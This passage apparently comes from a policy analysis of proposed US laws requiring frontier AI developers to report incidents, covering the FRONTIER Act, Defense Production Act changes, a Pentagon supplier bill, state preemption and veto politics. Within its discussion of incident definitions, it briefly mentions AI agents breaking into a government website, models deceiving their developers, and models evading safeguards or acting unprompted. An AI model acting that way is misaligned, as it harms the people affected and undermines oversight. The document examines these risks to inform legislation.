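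A requirement in the text of a spending law is binding. Committees put many other requests in the reports that accompany their bills, and agencies usually comply to stay on good terms with the people who fund them. BIS has a particular reason to cooperate because it wants to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But a letter is easier to ignore than a funding condition. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga was still asking why the bureau had not acted on a letter about high-risk technology sectors that four committee chairmen had sent nine months earlier.

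This leverage is weaker when an agency can do the work with money it already has. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds, and the Treasury Department had not specifically requested money for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could restrict how the department uses its existing budget, but the President would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

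Congress already receives an annual report on the DPA from the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of agency heads. The report goes to the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees and covers how agencies plan to use the Act and how Congress might improve it. If Commerce surveyed AI developers again under section 705, the two committees could ask for the number of recipients and the response rate in the next report. But the report does not have to include companies' individual answers. It also does not have to cover the Anthropic directive, the FTC's subpoenas or the voluntary model reviews, because none of them relied on the DPA.

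## Writing a reporting duty into law

Congress could avoid many of these limits by requiring frontier developers to report regularly, whether or not they sell to the government or want its goodwill. No federal law requires this yet, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed their own laws.

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later split into smaller bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for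 a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.

Another group of lawmakers is working on the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but the sponsors have not released the bill's text. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does not appear to have left committee.

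| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Main deadlines | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for larger companies | 72 hours for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens life | Yearly audits, plus assessments every six months for the largest companies; up to $1 million per violation per day |
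| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Compliance before release | Energy Department testing; at least $1 million a day |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | 15 days for an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens life | No compulsory audit; up to $1 million per violation |
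| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours for an incident | A state oversight office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check compliance |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Two weeks to notify the European Commission of such a model; serious incidents "without undue delay" | The Commission can demand documents and test models; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

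### Whom to cover

Several of these laws and bills add a revenue or spending threshold to the compute threshold, which spares universities and small companies most of the cost of compliance.

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of requirements. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor. For developers that reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, outside assessors would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

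Requiring both revenue and spending can exclude developers of highly capable models. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing. It would not count as large under the FRONTIER Act or SB 53, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Anthropic's own proposal would cover it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company's June framework covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

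The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Commerce would have to ask Congress for a new law. The sponsors probably wanted to stop the agency from gradually regulating smaller companies, but letting it lower only the compute threshold would have carried less of that risk.

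### What to report and how quickly

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a government website and hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, and it also covers unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But it does not define "loss of control", so developers and regulators may well disagree about which events count as one.

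A short deadline lets others protect themselves sooner, but a longer one gives the company time to get the facts right, which was OpenAI's explanation for its late notice about the Medicare portal. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours and let the developer amend it later, which seems better. A 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by about August 15, almost four weeks before it told Services Australia. However, the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require a developer to tell the victim.

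The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that monitors its agents poorly will detect and report fewer incidents, so a reporting duty also needs minimum standards for monitoring.

A law triggered only by public release would miss models kept for internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to summarize the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with Commerce. It would not require advance notice of a training run, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November 30 outline that would require risk assessments before companies train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested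 that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

### Who checks the reports

Lawmakers can let companies hire auditors, require auditors to be licensed, or have the government do the testing. Company-hired auditors are the quickest to arrange, but an auditor that depends on a developer for business has a reason to please it. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the audit's result. It also requires developers to give auditors the records, staff and systems they reasonably need.

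For very large developers, the bill adds assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. These assessors would judge whether the company's protections were adequate, while the yearly auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified had inadequate protections, unless it had found the problem and recommended a suitable fix, which gives it a good reason to report problems. Assessors would be immune from most lawsuits, which may attract more firms but weakens their incentive to be careful.

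The assessments might also start late, because they become compulsory a year after Commerce first licenses an assessor that can take on a client. If the department licensed nobody, it could postpone them indefinitely.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department, which already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets, test the models. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied. Government testers would not depend on developers for fees, but they would need scarce staff and expensive hardware, and another copy of the weights would give thieves another target. The EU takes a middle course by letting the Commission test a model through remote access or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do so.

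Employees can reveal problems that auditors miss. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the main provisions of the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has none. Without these protections, a reporting law would be easier to evade, especially for models used only inside the company.

### What Congress would see

Congress would learn little about incidents under the FRONTIER Act. Companies would report them to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would send Congress an annual summary, starting by January 1, 2028. The summary would combine the incidents and omit the companies' names, so a committee could not use it to check whether a particular developer had kept its promises. Senators also might not get to question the nominee at a confirmation hearing, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under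 Secretary.

House Democratic committee leaders have requested direct 48-hour reports. These would prevent an agency from filtering the information, but would also put sensitive details in offices poorly equipped to assess or protect them. A drafter could instead require Commerce to give named reports to the relevant committees in confidence. The FRONTIER Act limits incident reports to personnel with "a specific need to know" and does not mention committees, so the department might cite that phrase to refuse a committee's request. Adding a sentence that guarantees committees access would prevent that dispute.

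The bill exempts the assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but not incident reports, which would have to rely on the general protection for confidential business information. The bill also seems to contradict itself on audits. Under one paragraph, Commerce gets a copy with the company's redactions, while another requires the company to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

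The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Within three days, four congressional committees would receive the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment. Commerce would have to explain such an order to Congress far sooner than it explained the June directive to Anthropic, if it has explained that directive at all.

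### What a breach costs

Daily penalties suit a missed deadline because they grow until the company complies. If Larkfield submitted an incident report 30 days late, the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty would be $30 million. That would hurt a small developer but might not deter one that spends billions on each new model. The EU's 3% limit grows with a company's worldwide revenue, so Larkfield, with revenue of $20 billion, could be fined up to $600 million.

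Very large fines could discourage a developer that discovers an old incident from reporting it, because the developer would have to admit that the report is late. A law could reduce the penalty for developers that come forward on their own and increase it for those that hide an incident. The FRONTIER Act does not make that distinction for late reports. It bars knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish with new models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

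Defying an emergency order would carry much heavier penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and, for a willful violation, up to ten years in prison. The power to issue these orders is also the part of the bill most open to abuse, since the Secretary could act first and hold a hearing afterward. A provisional order would last at most about 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would instead make the department ask a federal judge to halt the model, and would bar other agencies from suspending it. Requiring a judge's approval would protect better against political pressure but might delay action in a real emergency.

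### Turning a company's framework into law

California's law requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The FRONTIER Act copies this approach. If Larkfield promised in its framework to finish testing a model before release, releasing it with testing unfinished would break the law.

This lets legislators impose binding duties without deciding which tests every company should run. It also lets the duties change with the technology, which is useful when a test can become outdated within months.

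The main objection to legally enforcing companies' own commitments is that it rewards weak promises. Suppose Larkfield promises to run three named tests and publish the results within ten days, and a competitor promises to test "as appropriate". Larkfield could face a penalty for publishing on day eleven, while the competitor could do much less without breaking the law. Lawyers at both companies would have a reason to make the next framework vaguer. The low grades that Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks suggest that those frameworks already had little detail.

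The FRONTIER Act directs Commerce to set minimum requirements within 180 days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as "narrow", so much would depend on whether the rules required particular safeguards or only required companies to discuss each subject. The outside assessors could also criticize a weak framework, but they would apply the broad standard of whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Competent assessors could disagree about that, and a developer might look for an assessor that was easier to satisfy.

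Companies could also still rewrite their frameworks. They would have to publish a justification within 30 days of an important change, so a developer could weaken a promise, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Requiring notice before a change took effect, except in emergencies, would fix this. Even without that requirement, the law would improve on the present situation, because a court could enforce whichever version applied at the time.

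### Changing the Defense Production Act instead

Congress could also add AI reporting to the Defense Production Act (DPA). The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is the main proposal to rewrite that law. The House Financial Services Committee reported the bill to the full House on April 15, but in September Congress chose a short extension of the existing Act.

The bill would make several changes to Title I, which covers priority orders:

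- The President could use these powers only where "necessary" for the national defense, instead of "necessary or appropriate".
- The maximum fine for violating Title I would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The President would need a declared emergency or disaster to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and such controls would normally end after a year.

The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency requirement as a limit on priority orders, but the text seems to apply it only to control of the civilian market. So it might not stop the Pentagon from using a priority order to demand an AI model for military use, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic. The higher fine applies to Title I and would not by itself raise the fine for refusing a demand for information under section 705.

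None of these changes would settle whether section 705 covers AI safety reports. Congress could do that by naming frontier developers in the section and listing what they must report, such as planned training runs, the security of model weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Developers would then lose their best argument, that the reports don't help administer the Act, but they could still raise constitutional objections. BIS could start collecting the reports quickly because it has already written a survey and a draft rule.

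But explicit authority would not guarantee any reports, because a president who disliked the idea could decline to ask for them. Congress would have to write that the President "shall" collect the reports, give committees access to them, and exempt the duty from the DPA's expiry date. A separate law might be simpler than making all these changes to the DPA.

### Reports from the Pentagon's suppliers

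A narrower Senate bill would rely on the Defense Department's buying power. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. The bill would cover companies that have AI deals with the department worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. The department would have 180 days to issue the rules.

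Suppliers would have to explain their security practices, list who has access to model weights, and disclose past cases of models evading safeguards or taking unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that it was serious.

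The 90-day certificate is particularly useful because it would make someone at the company keep checking an answer that might otherwise be out of date within weeks. The bill would probably face fewer legal objections than a duty on the whole industry, since a company can avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. But it would miss developers without large military contracts, which may soon include Anthropic. The reports would go to the department, so a committee would still have to ask for them.

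### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

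It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare state laws already in force. Saxena reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which suggests that it would preempt them. That could leave a gap, because the ban on state laws has no delayed start, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The introduced bill's preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

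Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that conflicting laws would burden smaller businesses most. That argument is good for AI rules in general but weaker for incident reports, which mostly concern companies that can afford to file the same report several times. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, mainly about extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

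The leading developers have also tried to shape state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over Illinois's law, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that can become a national standard. Federal rules modeled on those laws would meet less resistance from the companies, though perhaps because the companies had already made the rules easier to comply with.

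Opponents of strict regulation have tried to override state laws without offering comparable federal duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House also opposed a Utah bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state senate. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, argued that 50 different state laws could make the United States fall behind China.

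Safety advocates mostly accept a national standard but don't want to give up stronger state laws for it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state law made it harmful overall. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued that neither the President nor the Federal Trade Commission can preempt state law on its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Other critics find reporting rules far too modest, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI.

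Trahan's rewrite would make the federal law a minimum and let stronger state laws stand, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise the same. States could still respond to new dangers, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, one has a shorter deadline and the other a broader definition of an incident. Congress could reduce duplicate reporting by letting a company send one report to Commerce and every state that wants it, while leaving states free to ask for more.

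### Getting a bill past the President

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) forecasts openings for bipartisan legislation but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain under divided government. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. With 259 House seats, they would need about 31 House Republicans, along with 11 Republican senators, to override a veto.

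In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto might require weakening the bill until it was of little use. He sees signs that incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protections could win much larger majorities. Sponsors could also attach those provisions to legislation the President needs, such as a renewal of the Defense Production Act, so that a veto would also deny him the Act's other powers.
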